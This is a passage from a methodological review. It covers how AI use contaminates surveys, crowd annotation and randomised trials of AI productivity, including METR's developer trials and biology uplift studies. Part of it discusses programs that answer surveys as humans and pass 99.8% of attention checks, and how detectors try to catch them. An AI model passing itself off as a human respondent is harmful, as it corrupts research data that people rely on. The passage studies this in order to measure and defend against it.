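Supervision can stop writers from using chatbots during a session, but they may have used them earlier that day. A supervised text from 2026 therefore represents Y(0, p), the writing of an unaided person in a world where AI is widespread. Comparing other texts with it would understate the total effect of chatbots on prose.

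### A right to uncontaminated data?

Burden and colleagues argue that if clean data are scarce, companies that gathered large datasets before 2022 may have an advantage that money can't buy. This applies especially to companies that run email, messaging, grammar-checking or photo-storage services, because they hold private material that never appeared on the web. Popular chatbots also collect ratings from millions of users. These ratings improve the chatbots, which attracts more users, while the chatbots' output makes the public web less useful to newcomers.

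Competition law offers only limited help. In the EU, authorities can act against contracts that stop a data owner from licensing to anyone else, and they can make data sharing a condition of a merger. Most refusals to share involve neither such a contract nor a merger. In those cases, a newcomer would have to prove that the data holder dominates a market and is hindering competitors by refusing access, and the holder could reply that privacy, copyright or trade secrets justify the refusal. These cases take years, and even a newcomer that won might not get a copy of the data, since a court could allow it only to query the data or to train a model where they are stored. Germany passed a rule specifically for data access in 2021, but Burden and colleagues say it has yet to prove effective.

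They propose requiring large holders to share their clean data for reasonable compensation. They also propose a "data trustee", perhaps an international organisation, to store surviving data from before 2022 and add new material whose origin it can verify. Commercial developers would pay for access, while access could be free for some non-commercial research.

Privacy is a serious objection, because the data that newcomers can't get elsewhere are largely other people's emails, messages and photographs. A central store would also be an attractive target for hackers, and Burden and colleagues acknowledge that someone could deliberately contaminate it. Copyright is another problem, because a company that holds a million articles may have no right to pass them on, and the people who wrote them may not want any AI company to train on them.

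The competition argument also makes two doubtful assumptions, that clean data are essential and that newcomers can't get them. The experiments on accumulation suggest that developers can avoid collapse by keeping old data in the mix, and anyone can download Common Crawl's pre-2022 snapshots for free. Early collectors have more private data, but nobody has shown how much that improves their models. Burden and colleagues concede that the eventual harm from contamination is uncertain, but argue for precaution because the damage would be hard to undo.

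Precaution supports preserving old data more strongly than it supports forcing companies to share it, because a deleted archive cannot be recovered, whereas lawmakers can settle the terms of access later. Researchers who study the effects of AI need far less data than developers do. A few thousand reliably dated essays or messages can be enough to estimate a false positive rate or a change in vocabulary, and a trustee could let researchers run these analyses without releasing the documents.

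## Surveys and annotation when the answers come from AI

A pollster can't learn what voters think this week from old documents, so surveys need new answers. Many researchers buy them through online platforms such as Prolific and Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk), where people earn a small sum for each study they complete. Researchers who build and test AI models use the same platforms for annotation, in which people label texts or rate a model's output. These answers and labels are AI-free baselines only if people produced them without using AI.

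AI can get into survey answers in three ways. Someone may paste in a chatbot's answer, so the researcher records the chatbot's opinion as a person's. Someone may write an answer and have a chatbot improve it, which usually keeps the opinion but spoils the text as a sample of human writing. Or a program may complete the whole survey, which adds a respondent who does not exist. Researchers can rarely tell from the finished text whether a chatbot wrote it or only edited it, so *A Penny for Your Prompts* (Xu and Malkin, 2026), an experiment with 250 online participants, counted both as AI use.

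### How many answers involve AI

Early estimates of AI use by crowd workers were high. For *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023) paid MTurk workers to summarise research abstracts. They used keystroke records and an AI-text detector to estimate that 33% to 46% of the workers had used a language model. They warned that chatbots might be less suited to other tasks.

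In *Generative AI Meets Open-Ended Survey Responses*, Zhang, Xu and Alvero (2025) found that 34% of participants from an online platform said they had used AI to help answer open-ended survey questions. According to the Stanford Graduate School of Business, Xu first heard of the problem from a colleague who had noticed answers that were longer than usual, contained fewer typos and were "suspiciously nice". The team also compared AI answers with human answers from three studies that predate ChatGPT. The AI answers were more alike and more positive, especially about social groups. That would be a serious problem in a study of prejudice, where hostile answers matter most.

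These figures are shares of people, though, so a person who has used a chatbot once counts as much as one who always does. *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) instead measured the share of completed studies in which ChatGPT contributed to the answers. It matched the ChatGPT histories of 408 Prolific workers who used ChatGPT at least weekly with records of 712,930 completed studies from December 2022 to February 2026. It then used a language model to classify whether conversations during a study had contributed to the worker's answers. By this measure, 68% of the workers had used ChatGPT on a study at least once, but only 1% of the completed studies had such help, and that share did not grow over the three years. Of the assisted studies, 64% came from 21 workers.

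The 1% may be too low, because three-quarters of these workers also used other AI services, whose histories the team did not collect. It may also be too high for Prolific as a whole, because the sample left out people who rarely use ChatGPT. The rate in a particular study could also differ greatly from this average over all kinds of studies. If one study in fifty asked for text summaries, and a third of the answers in those studies had AI help, they would account for two-thirds of the 1%.

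The platform matters even more than the task. In summer 2025, Xu and Malkin ran the same five-minute survey about drones and privacy on Prolific and MTurk. They suspected 8% of the 50 Prolific participants and 84% of the 49 MTurk participants of using AI, based on copying, pasting and participants' own admissions. They looked for repeated copying and pasting, because a single instance is weak evidence of AI use. In a pilot study reported in *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research*, Rilla and colleagues (2025) saw 45% of participants copy or paste something, which is at best an upper limit on AI use.

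### Automated respondents

*The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research* (Westwood, 2025) presents a program that answers surveys as a person would. It passed 99.8% of attention checks, questions that researchers include to catch careless or automated respondents. Westwood concluded that researchers can no longer assume a coherent answer comes from a human.

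A program's ability to pass doesn't show that many programs are taking surveys. In *Reply to Westwood*, Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) object that Westwood's program only had to complete a survey, whereas a program on a real panel would also need an account with a believable history, which the platform monitors across many studies. One of them works for Prolific and another used to advise it, so they have an interest in the matter, but the distinction is sound.

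Several teams have since looked for automated respondents on real platforms. *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers* (Gordon, Rothschild and colleagues, 2026) tested 5,200 participants from ten platforms and flagged 11% to 16% of those on MTurk, but 1% or less on every other platform. The flagged answers were inconsistent and showed poor comprehension. Chatbots the team ran on the same survey did better than people on nearly every measure, so the flagged answers probably came from older, cruder scripts.

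Prolific funded this study and supplied the checking tool. According to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?*, the tool caught all 125 surveys that five AI systems had completed and wrongly flagged none of the 124 that people had completed. Even with no errors in 124 surveys, the false positive rate could be as high as about 2.4%, so the 1% could all be false alarms. The tool may also miss AI systems unlike the five it was tested on, and Westwood points out that outsiders cannot examine it.

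*Generative Gap Filling* (2026) reports that 98% of the Prolific respondents in *Mission Possible*, by Celebi, Exley and colleagues, passed a video check that only 17% of AI agents passed. These figures give a rough upper limit on the share of agents among Prolific respondents. If every respondent who failed was an agent, and real agents fail as often as the tested ones did (83% of the time), agents made up 2.4% of the sample (0.02 / 0.83).

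The highest figures come from *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, in which between 6% and 41% of participants on seven platforms failed tests meant to expose AI. Among people who took the tests in person, 2.4% failed. But some of the 41% may be careless humans, since people alone at home and in a hurry may fail more often than people with a researcher in the room. The Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots* describes research in which suspected bots turned out to be people abroad who knew little English and wanted the money.

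Automated respondents were probably rare on the better panels up to early 2026. That could change fast, and Gordon told Retraction Watch that he would not feel confident predicting even a couple of months ahead.

### What a few false answers do to a result

Let a be the automated share of respondents, p the percentage of real people who choose some answer, and q the percentage of automated respondents who choose it. The survey then shows

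observed percentage = (1 − a) × p + a × q

If 5% of respondents are automated and all choose the same side of a question that splits humans evenly, the survey shows 0.95 × 50 + 0.05 × 100 = 52.5%, and a tie looks like a five-point lead. A bigger sample makes the false lead more convincing. The margin of error is about three points with 1,000 respondents, so a careful pollster would still treat the result as a possible tie, but it falls to about one point with 10,000, which makes the lead look certain.

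The error is a × (q − p), where a is the share of respondents that are automated, q is the rate at which they report a trait, and p is the true rate among people. When the trait is rare, the error can be larger than the true rate. If 1% of people have an unusual habit, and 5% of respondents are automated and claim it half the time, the estimate rises to 3.45%.

False answers can bias an experiment's result in either direction. Sehgal and colleagues cite a simulation in which AI assistance with 10% of answers reduced a treatment effect from 0.40 to 0.36 standard deviations. That reduction would be expected if the treatment had no effect on the assisted answers, since it could then affect only the other 90%. In another projection, 4.4% of answers inflated a result by 2.3 percentage points. By the formula above, those answers would have to differ from the rest by about 52 points, which is possible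 on a question where chatbots nearly all give the same answer and people do not.

Chatbots tend to give similar answers. Xu and Malkin scored how similar in meaning their participants' answers were, with 1 for identical. Suspected AI answers averaged 0.54 and the others 0.35. A typical suspected AI answer also had 31 words and four themes, compared with 12 words and one theme for the rest. AI answers therefore look richer than human ones individually but vary less as a group.

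Uniform answers change the spread of the data as well as the average. Take a seven-point scale on which people's answers have a mean of 4 and a variance of 4, and let a share a of all answers come from AI and have the same value m. The variance of the whole sample is

(1 − a) × 4 + a × (1 − a) × (m − 4)²

If human answers to a survey question have a mean of 4 and a variance of 4, replacing a fifth of them with AI answers that are all 4s lowers the variance to 3.2. The public then looks more moderate than it is, and the calculated margin of error is too small. If the AI answers are all 7s, the variance rises to 4.64. Identical AI answers reduce the variance only when they are fairly close to the human average, as a chatbot's cautious answers often would be.

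Automated respondents can create a correlation between unrelated answers or hide a real one. Suppose people's answers to two questions are uncorrelated, but 5% of respondents are automated and score two standard deviations above the human average on both. The data then show a correlation of 0.17, which would look like a solid finding in a sample of 1,000. If the true correlation were −0.2, the same respondents would hide it completely.

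In a Pew Research Center survey from November 2024, bogus respondents created false correlations, mostly without AI. Mercer (2026), in *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls*, analysed answers from 11,114 people in an opt-in sample, which people can sign up for themselves. Among them, 6% said they used a social network that does not exist, 9% that they had received money from an agency that closed in 1920, 10% that they had visited the International Space Station and 8% that they had served on a rare type of icebreaker. If these false claims were unrelated, about 29% of respondents would have made at least one. Only 18% did, because the same people made several. Taken at face value, the data would therefore show a correlation between serving on an icebreaker and visiting the space station.

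### Labels sold as human judgement

Mistakes in annotation can become part of an AI model. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 155 researchers, mostly in language technology. A hundred of them had paid crowd workers for written answers, 58 of these to evaluate models' output and 38 to train models. Forty-four had found AI-written answers in their data. More than half of those 44 had discarded such answers, but six had kept some without any special treatment.

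Commercial suppliers have the same trouble. Futurism reports that Mercor, a company that hires people to help train AI models, has caught some contractors using AI to rate AI output. Raters often state a preference by picking the better of two answers, and the developer trains a model to produce more answers like it. If a rater lets a chatbot pick, the developer trains the model on the chatbot's choices despite having paid for a person's.

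In evaluation, a model gains an unfair advantage when its own output ends up among the "human" labels. Say that unaided people agree with model A's labels on 70% of texts and with model B's on 74%, while the two models agree with each other on 75%. If workers copied a fifth of the labels from A, then

A's measured agreement = 0.8 × 70% + 0.2 × 100% = 76%

B's measured agreement = 0.8 × 74% + 0.2 × 75% = 74.2%

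Model A now comes first, although people agree more often with B.

AI suggestions can change human annotations even when workers don't cheat. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025), 410 annotators sorted quotations from community discussions into themes, such as reasons for hesitating over a vaccine. Some worked alone, while others saw labels suggested by GPT-4 or Llama and could accept or reject them. The suggestions did not make people faster, but most groups that saw them felt surer that they understood the task. Annotators also followed the suggestions often enough to change the mix of labels, and the models scored significantly higher against these labels than against those from people who had worked alone. On a subjective task several labels may be defensible, so a reviewer can approve each suggestion in good faith and still produce a different dataset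 than they would have alone.

Dataset builders often collect several labels per item and take the majority, which removes one worker's careless mistakes but not mistakes that workers share. If 30% of workers copy from the same chatbot and five people label each item, about 16% of items will have at least three copied labels, so the majority label will be the chatbot's. If only 1% copy, this would happen to about one item in 100,000.

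Detectors of AI-written text don't work on labels, which have no writing style to analyse. About half of the assisted submissions that Sehgal and colleagues found involved choices, ratings or exact answers, whereas Prolific's detector covers only free text. *Evaluating LLM-Contaminated Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (2025) proposes a statistical check. The researcher gets a chatbot's labels for the same items and tests whether a worker's labels match other workers' more closely than the chatbot's labels would explain. A worker who read the texts should share some judgements with other workers that the chatbot's labels don't capture. The check is less useful where people and chatbots nearly always agree, but copying also does less damage to the data there.

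### What keeps AI out, and whom else it keeps out

The simplest measure is to ask people not to use AI. *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work* (2023), a follow-up to the study of abstracts, found that about 30% of workers used a language model when nobody told them not to. Requests not to use one and blocked pasting reduced use by roughly half. In Xu and Malkin's experiment, suspected use on Prolific fell from four people in 50 to none with a request, a difference that could be due to chance. A request excludes nobody, and it also deters some automated respondents. Anthropic's browser agent refused to complete the survey in all 30 attempts when it asked for human answers.

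When Xu and Malkin blocked pasting on MTurk, AI use appeared to fall, but 29% of participants gave useless answers, such as "yes" to a question that asked for an explanation. Blocking can also hinder honest people who draft their answers in another program.

Researchers can also ask participants afterwards whether they used AI, and promise to pay them whatever they answer. This lets researchers set aside the assisted answers without punishing anyone, but many people who used AI don't admit it. Xu and Malkin made this promise on Prolific, and nobody there admitted using AI. Sehgal and colleagues asked 504 Prolific workers directly whether they had ever used AI on a study, and 11% said yes. Another 1,996 workers reported only how many statements on a list were true of them, so nobody could tell which ones. Comparing lists with and without the statement about AI gave an estimate of 14%. Yet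 63% of the workers in this survey used ChatGPT weekly. If they resembled the weekly users whose histories the team examined, at least 43% should have said yes. Some may have forgotten a single use years ago, but the gap is too large to treat admissions as a measure of AI use.

*Hybrid Panels* (2026) suggests panels whose participants may use AI openly under agreed conditions. Participants would then have less reason to hide their AI use, but researchers who need unaided answers would still have to get them elsewhere.

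Identity checks are meant to remove fake respondents, but they also exclude many real people. Mercer compared three ways of screening the Pew sample. The first removed anyone who made an impossible claim, such as having taken a trip to the space station. The second was a commercial test that respondents take before the survey. The third kept only people whose names and addresses matched a national file of registered voters.

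| Screening | Respondents removed | Said "yes" to 10 or more of 15 questions | Harris's lead over Trump in 2024 vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 7% | 0 points |
| Impossible claims | 18% | 1% | 3 points |
| Commercial test | 48% | 2% | 6 points |
| Voter file | 64% | 12% | 7 points |

Matching respondents to the voter file removed the most people and left the worst data. About half the sample declined to give a name and address, and they were more reliable than those who agreed. Matching therefore excluded people who value their privacy, along with people who are not registered to vote.

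The last column conflicts with the election result for every method, because Trump won. The sample contained too many genuine Harris voters, and bogus respondents had masked this because most of them claimed to have voted for Trump. Removing the false answers was still right, but it made the headline figure less accurate.

Verification also falls short for small groups, where researchers need it most. NORC, a survey organisation at the University of Chicago, notes that most suppliers cannot verify everyone and go outside their verified panel to fill quotas for these groups. Even verified respondents can paste in a chatbot's answer.

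For assisted answers, it makes more sense to screen people by their record over many studies. Without the 21 heaviest users, the assisted share in Sehgal and colleagues' data would have been 0.4% instead of 1%. Platforms hardly use such records to discourage anyone. Workers received payment for all 60 assisted submissions where the instructions clearly forbade AI and a payment decision was on record. Celebi and colleagues recommend running a preliminary study and inviting only those who answered it well. This produces a sample of diligent people, which is fine for testing a theory of memory but not for estimating how many people read the terms of a loan.

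Panels that recruit offline by random sampling give the best protection against automated respondents, because people cannot sign themselves up. In an earlier Pew comparison, 8% of opt-in respondents answered "yes" to at least 10 of 16 yes/no questions, compared with 1% to 2% on randomly recruited panels. Real members can still consult a chatbot at home. An interviewer in the room can prevent this, but in-person studies usually reach a narrower range of people.

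Some researchers may not want to stop respondents from using AI. Lin (2026), in *Artificial-Intelligence-Mediated Contamination in Online Research*, asks when AI help should count as part of how people normally respond. The answer depends on what the study is trying to estimate. A memory test requires people to answer unaided. But if many voters will ask a chatbot before voting in a referendum, the answers they give a pollster with its help may predict their votes better.

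## Randomised trials when the control group uses AI or refuses to go without it

Researchers can randomly assign permission to use AI, but they have much less control over who uses it. Trials of AI often last for weeks and most participants have a chatbot on their own phone, so keeping them off AI is harder than keeping one respondent off it during a half-hour interview.

Suppose AI raises everybody's score on a test by 10 points. Everyone in the treated arm, the group assigned to have AI, uses it, but so do 30% of the control group. The controls' average then includes 30% of the benefit, or 3 points, and the two arms differ by only 7. If the effect is the same for everyone,

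measured difference = true effect × (share of treated arm using AI − share of controls using AI)

People in the treated arm who don't use the AI dilute the result in the same way. If only 80% of the treated arm uses it, the gap in use falls to 50 percentage points and the measured difference falls to 5.

A smaller difference is harder to distinguish from chance. The sample a trial needs is inversely proportional to the square of the effect, so detecting a 7-point difference instead of a 10-point one takes about twice as many people (1/0.7² ≈ 2). Detecting a 5-point difference takes four times as many.

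### Dividing by the gap in use

The 7 points are the intention-to-treat effect, which compares everyone assigned to have AI with everyone assigned to go without it, whether or not they complied. This comparison is fair because it keeps the two groups as they were randomly assigned. It also estimates practical effects, such as what a school would gain by giving all its pupils a chatbot when 30% already use one. It does not show what AI does for a person who uses it.

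To estimate that, researchers divide the measured difference by the gap in AI use between the two arms. Here, 7 divided by 0.7 gives the true 10 points. But the corrected figure describes only people who use AI if the trial gives it to them and otherwise do not. Some people in both arms would have used AI anyway. Assignment did not change whether they used it, so the trial cannot measure what AI does for them.

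People who would use AI even in the control group may well benefit most from it. If they would gain 30 points and everybody else 10, the average gain is 16, but the trial still measures 7 and the correction still gives 10.

To correct for AI use in the control group, researchers need to know how many controls really used it. If 30% did but only 10% admit it, researchers will divide the measured effect of 7 by 0.9 and get 7.8, when they should divide by 0.7 and get 10. The correction increases the margin of error in proportion to the estimate, so it doesn't restore lost precision. A result of 7 plus or minus 4 becomes 10 plus or minus 5.7. The correction also assumes that assignment affects results only through AI use, which is false if people become discouraged when they learn they are in the control group.

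Removing control participants who used AI can make the bias worse. If people mostly turn to a chatbot when they are struggling, removing them leaves an unusually able control group, and AI then looks less useful than it is. Researchers can't remove the matching people from the treated arm, because everyone there uses AI and there is no way to tell who would have broken the rules if assigned to the control group.

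### METR's 2025 trial

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes METR's first trial with programmers. The researchers paid 16 programmers $150 an hour to work on large open-source projects to which they had already contributed for an average of five years.

Each programmer listed real tasks, such as bugs to fix, and predicted how long each one would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided, for each task, whether they could use AI. Because they had listed the tasks in advance, programmers with AI could not inflate the results by splitting the work into smaller pieces or writing longer code.

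When random assignment allowed AI, programmers could use any tool they liked, or none. They mostly used Cursor, a code editor with AI features, with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet models. When AI was not allowed, they could not use generative AI, including autocompletion based on language models. They could still use older autocompletion and search engines, some of which use AI internally. So the trial measured the effect of being allowed to use generative AI, compared with having only the other programming tools of early 2025.

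The 246 tasks took two hours on average, and programmers took 19% longer when they were allowed to use AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%). They had predicted that AI would cut the time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had cut it by 20%. Outside experts also wrongly expected AI to save time, with economists predicting a 39% reduction and machine-learning researchers 38%.

Becker and colleagues examined 20 possible explanations for the slowdown, using screen recordings, interviews and data from the projects. They found evidence for five and against six, and no clear answer on the rest. Many of the likely causes were specific to experienced people working on mature projects with high standards, so the result does not show that AI slowed programmers in general, even in early 2025.

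Recht (2025) objects in *Are developers finally out of a job* that the trial breaks the assumption of no interference. Each programmer worked both with and without AI, in any order and sometimes on several tasks at once. Something a programmer learned from a chatbot on Monday could therefore speed up a task done without AI on Tuesday. Recht argues that the result then depends on a statistical model in which AI multiplies the typical time for every task by the same factor.

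The objection is sound in principle, but the carry-over would have to be large to explain the whole result. If carry-over had cut the time for tasks without AI by 5%, the true slowdown would be about 13%. If AI actually had no effect on speed, carry-over would have to cut those times by 16% to produce the 19% slowdown.

### Programmers who kept their best tasks back

METR began another trial in August 2025 with newer AI tools. Ten of the original programmers and 47 new ones supplied more than 800 tasks from 143 projects. With AI, tasks took 18% less time for the returning programmers (from 38% less to 9% more) and 4% less for the new ones (from 15% less to 9% more), but both intervals include zero.

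Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) explain in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* why they don't trust these estimates. Some programmers refused to take part, and 30% to 50% of those who did take part told METR in surveys that they had withheld some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One avoided tasks that would take 20 hours by hand but two hours with AI, so the trial left out tasks on which AI would have saved 90% of the time.

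METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. It thinks programmers refused mainly because they had come to expect more from AI, but the lower pay probably contributed, so the refusals do not measure attachment to AI alone.

More tasks were lost after random assignment. Some programmers were less likely to finish a task if they had to do it without AI, and one finished none of those tasks. This can hide a real benefit. Suppose nine out of ten tasks take two hours each without AI and the tenth takes ten hours, for an average of 2.8 hours. With AI, all ten get done in an average of two hours, a saving of 29%. If programmers without AI give up on the ten-hour task, the tasks they finish also average two hours, so the saving doesn't appear in the data.

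Even the recorded times were doubtful for people who used AI agents, which work through a task with little supervision. If an agent runs for three hours while the programmer spends half an hour directing it and the rest on an unrelated task, the programmer could report either three hours or half an hour for the AI-assisted task. Several programmers told METR that they found such times hard to report. Some also said that the quality of their work differed with and without AI, so tasks that took the same time were not always done equally well.

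### How much can selection hide?

Say that AI saves 5% of the time on the 60% of tasks that programmers submit, and would save 50% on the 40% that they withhold. The trial reports 5%. The average saving over all tasks is

0.6 × 5% + 0.4 × 50% = 23%

The randomisation worked here, and 5% is the right answer for the tasks in the trial, but programmers withheld the tasks they most wanted AI for. The error is larger if the withheld tasks are also longer. If each submitted task takes two hours and each withheld one takes six, AI would save 35% of all working time, but the trial's estimate would still be 5%.

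The shares in this example are invented. METR's 30% to 50% cannot replace them because it is the share of programmers who held back tasks, not the share of tasks held back. A programmer who held back one task in twenty counts the same as one who held back half. If people held back only 10% of all tasks, the average saving in the example would be 9.5%.

AI may also help less with the withheld tasks than programmers think. They chose which tasks to withhold by how much they expected AI to help, and in the 2025 trial the expected gains turned out to be losses. If AI would save 10% on the withheld 40% of tasks, the overall saving would be 7%, close to the trial's 5% for the tasks that were not withheld.

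The later trial's data provide a partial check on these expectations. TFD (2026), a blogger, reanalysed them in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* and found that AI saved 6% overall. It saved 12% on tasks where programmers had predicted it would save them at least an hour, and 5% on the others. The predictions were therefore informative, but the difference was modest, and TFD had chosen the one-hour cut-off partly because it made the difference larger.

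TFD then made a rough allowance for selection. It assumed that half of the tasks and half of the programmers were missing, and that the missing ones would have benefited unusually strongly. Each absent programmer was assumed to gain about as much as the person in the trial whose speed improved most. This raised the estimated saving to 20%, which TFD presents as a deliberately generous scenario rather than a best guess.

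Researchers can still calculate bounds without knowing the missing results. These are the lowest and highest averages consistent with their assumptions. In the trial that measured a 5% time saving on 60% of tasks, the overall saving is between 3% and 39% if AI saves between 0% and 90% of the time on the withheld tasks. If AI might also slow those tasks down by up to 20%, the lower bound drops to −5%.

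These bounds are too wide to be of much use to an employer. Assuming that withheld tasks benefit from AI at least as much as submitted ones raises the lower bound to 5%. METR makes a similar assumption when it calls its estimates a likely lower bound on the true speed-up, and TFD's comparison gives that assumption some support. But the lower bound also has a margin of error. For the new programmers, the data are consistent with anything from a 15% saving to a 9% slowdown, so they do not establish a saving of at least 4%.

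Tasks that people abandon after random assignment allow tighter bounds on the speed-up from AI, because researchers know how many there are. Suppose programmers finish 95 of 100 tasks with AI and 80 of 100 without it, and that AI never causes anyone to abandon a task they would otherwise have finished. Then 15 of the 95 would have gone unfinished without AI, and the other 80 are comparable with the control group's 80. Researchers can't tell which 15 to remove, but removing the 15 that took longest gives the largest possible speed-up, and removing the 15 that took the least time gives the smallest.

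Knowing how many tasks people withhold would help just as much. Researchers could ask programmers in a trial to list every task they plan to do that week, including those they won't submit, and predict how long each will take. That would take a few minutes and would replace the invented 40% with a measured share.

### What METR has measured since

METR considered several new designs, including shorter trials with higher pay and trials that assign each programmer to work either always or never with AI. The second design would stop programmers from choosing tasks to suit the random assignment, but more of them would refuse to take part.

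METR points out in a report on a survey from early 2026 that trials that forbid AI may also become more expensive as AI improves. If AI makes people three times as fast, a task that costs two hours' pay in the AI arm costs six in the control arm. In the same survey, the median participant said they would give up 29% of their salary to keep AI for a month, though METR considers this weak evidence because some answers exceeded the person's whole estimated salary.

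The survey asked 349 technical workers how much AI helped them. The median answers were that it made them three times as fast but made their work only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, depending on how the question about value was worded. Both can be true if, for example, a researcher uses AI to build in an hour a data dashboard that would have taken days by hand, but that nobody would have built without AI.

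Even the lower figures may be too high. About 2% of the people METR emailed responded, and they may be unusually keen on AI. METR's own staff, who know how badly programmers misjudged their speed in 2025, reported the smallest gains of any group. Seven people answered ten times or more to at least two of the questions about value. METR could look at public work by two of them, and was confident that both had overstated their gains.

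METR has also used transcripts instead of a control group to look for an upper limit on productivity gains. The analysis, listed in METR's *Notes* with its other less formal research, covers 5,305 transcripts of its staff working with an AI coding agent. Transcripts can show how long the same work would have taken by hand, but they overstate the time saved if people give agents jobs they would otherwise have skipped.

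Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, calculated that AI coding agents had more than doubled individual researchers' output, though others at METR disagree. The calculation was based on Anthropic's report that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. It assumes that a line of code is worth as much as it was before 2025. If AI uses twice as many lines to do the same job, the eightfold increase in code is only a fourfold increase in work done. Becker and colleagues avoided such measures in 2025 for this reason.

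*Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) compared Anthropic with its own past. Over 11 weeks, a small team examined data on the company's models, computing power and staff, and interviewed about 15 employees. The team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before (summarised in Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). The estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times the previous pace depending on how the team analysed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 times when the team included other companies' models.

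No one can observe how fast Anthropic would have improved its models in 2026 without AI's help. METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI, and is confident that faster growth in computing power does not explain it. Outsiders can check this only to a limited extent, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

METR returned to randomisation in November 2026 with a pilot, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), that did not ask anybody to give up AI. Participants all had eight hours of active working time to make the same model fine-tuning script run faster, and METR randomly gave them either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to get as far as people with Opus 4.6 got in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times.

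The pilot sets one fixed task, so participants cannot hold back their favourite tasks, and both arms use AI, so they have less reason to decline to take part. However, it measures only what the newer model adds to the older one on that task, not the effect of using AI compared with working without it.

### A control group behind a firewall

Researchers who do need a control group without AI can supply the computers and block whatever they don't want participants to use. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) did this for eight weeks in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, who attended up to 39 four-hour sessions and attempted five practical tasks. Half could use only the internet, and the other half could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI.

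Everyone worked on laptops and phones that the researchers provided. For the control group, firewalls on the devices and the network blocked AI companies' websites and the AI summaries in search results. Both groups could read discussion forums but not post on them, and had no access to email or messaging. The groups worked in separate rooms and were not supposed to study the tasks at home. Before random assignment, everyone had four hours of training in using AI, so that the treatment group would not fail merely because people did not know how to write a prompt.

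In a survey at the end, four of the 76 controls admitted using AI to help with the study, in no more than a quarter of sessions. Even if those four had used it throughout, a measured effect of 10 points would have shrunk to about 9.5. People often don't admit to using AI, but if 12 controls had used it throughout, it would still have been 8.4. Excluding the four did not change any conclusion.

The trial's control group was clean, but far fewer people succeeded than expected. The main measure was whether people completed a sequence of three tasks. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it, but the actual rates were 6.6% without AI (five people) and 5.2% with it (four people). With so few successes, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, so its finding of no significant difference doesn't rule out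 a moderate benefit. A later analysis that pooled all five tasks estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62.

Twenty-five people left early or missed too many sessions. Following the intention-to-treat principle, the main analysis kept them in their assigned groups and counted them as not completing the tasks. On one task, 69% of the AI group and 55% of the controls succeeded, a difference that just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. Among regular attendees, the rates were 80% and 63%, and the difference was significant. The second comparison favours AI more but is less reliable, since the people who kept coming may have differed between the groups.

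The participants inevitably knew which group they were in. Over the eight weeks, the controls became more convinced that AI would have helped them, while the people who had it became less convinced that it did. A control group's frustration is therefore poor evidence of how much AI would have helped, as were the programmers' forecasts in METR's trial.

In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, a study of written and programming problems, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) relied more on trust. They told the control group not to use AI and to switch to Google's "Web" tab to avoid its AI summaries. Their platform recorded all use of the models it offered, but they could not rule out chatbot use elsewhere. They considered this unlikely because most participants on the written tasks were staff who worked on site for hourly pay and earned nothing extra for right answers.

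People with AI were about four times as accurate as the controls in this study. Undetected AI use among the controls would normally shrink the measured difference, so it is unlikely to explain such a large one. It would be a much more serious concern in a trial that found no difference. The two biology studies may also disagree for other reasons, most importantly that one tested written answers and code while the other tested hands-on work.

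### Rules for the control group

Zhang and colleagues' point about pay also has a drawback. Several of the 16 practitioners whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed preferred to give participants reasons to follow the rules rather than monitor them. But people with no stake in the result may not try as hard as they would at work or in an exam. Rewarding good answers makes their effort more realistic but also gives the control group a reason to cheat.

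The practitioners also suggested an "amnesty" after the study, like the survey researchers' promise to pay people regardless of what they admit, so that researchers can exclude anyone who broke the rules. It would be better to keep these people in the main comparison and use the share who admit breaking the rules to correct for dilution. Some will still not admit it, as happened with the Prolific workers, so device and network logs are a useful check.

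Spillovers, or interference between the two arms, are harder to correct. Suppose no control student uses a chatbot, but seeing outlines that classmates made with one raises every control student's mark by 2 points. A 10-point effect is then measured as 8. Dividing by the difference in usage between the arms doesn't correct the estimate, because that difference is still 100 percentage points.

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), a set of 33 guidelines drawn from medicine, psychology and other fields, recommends randomising groups that share information, such as whole classes, instead of individuals. This keeps most of the sharing within one arm. It also takes more people, because pupils in the same class tend to get similar results and so provide less information than unrelated pupils. With m pupils in a class and a correlation of ρ between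 classmates' results, the trial needs

1 + (m − 1) × ρ

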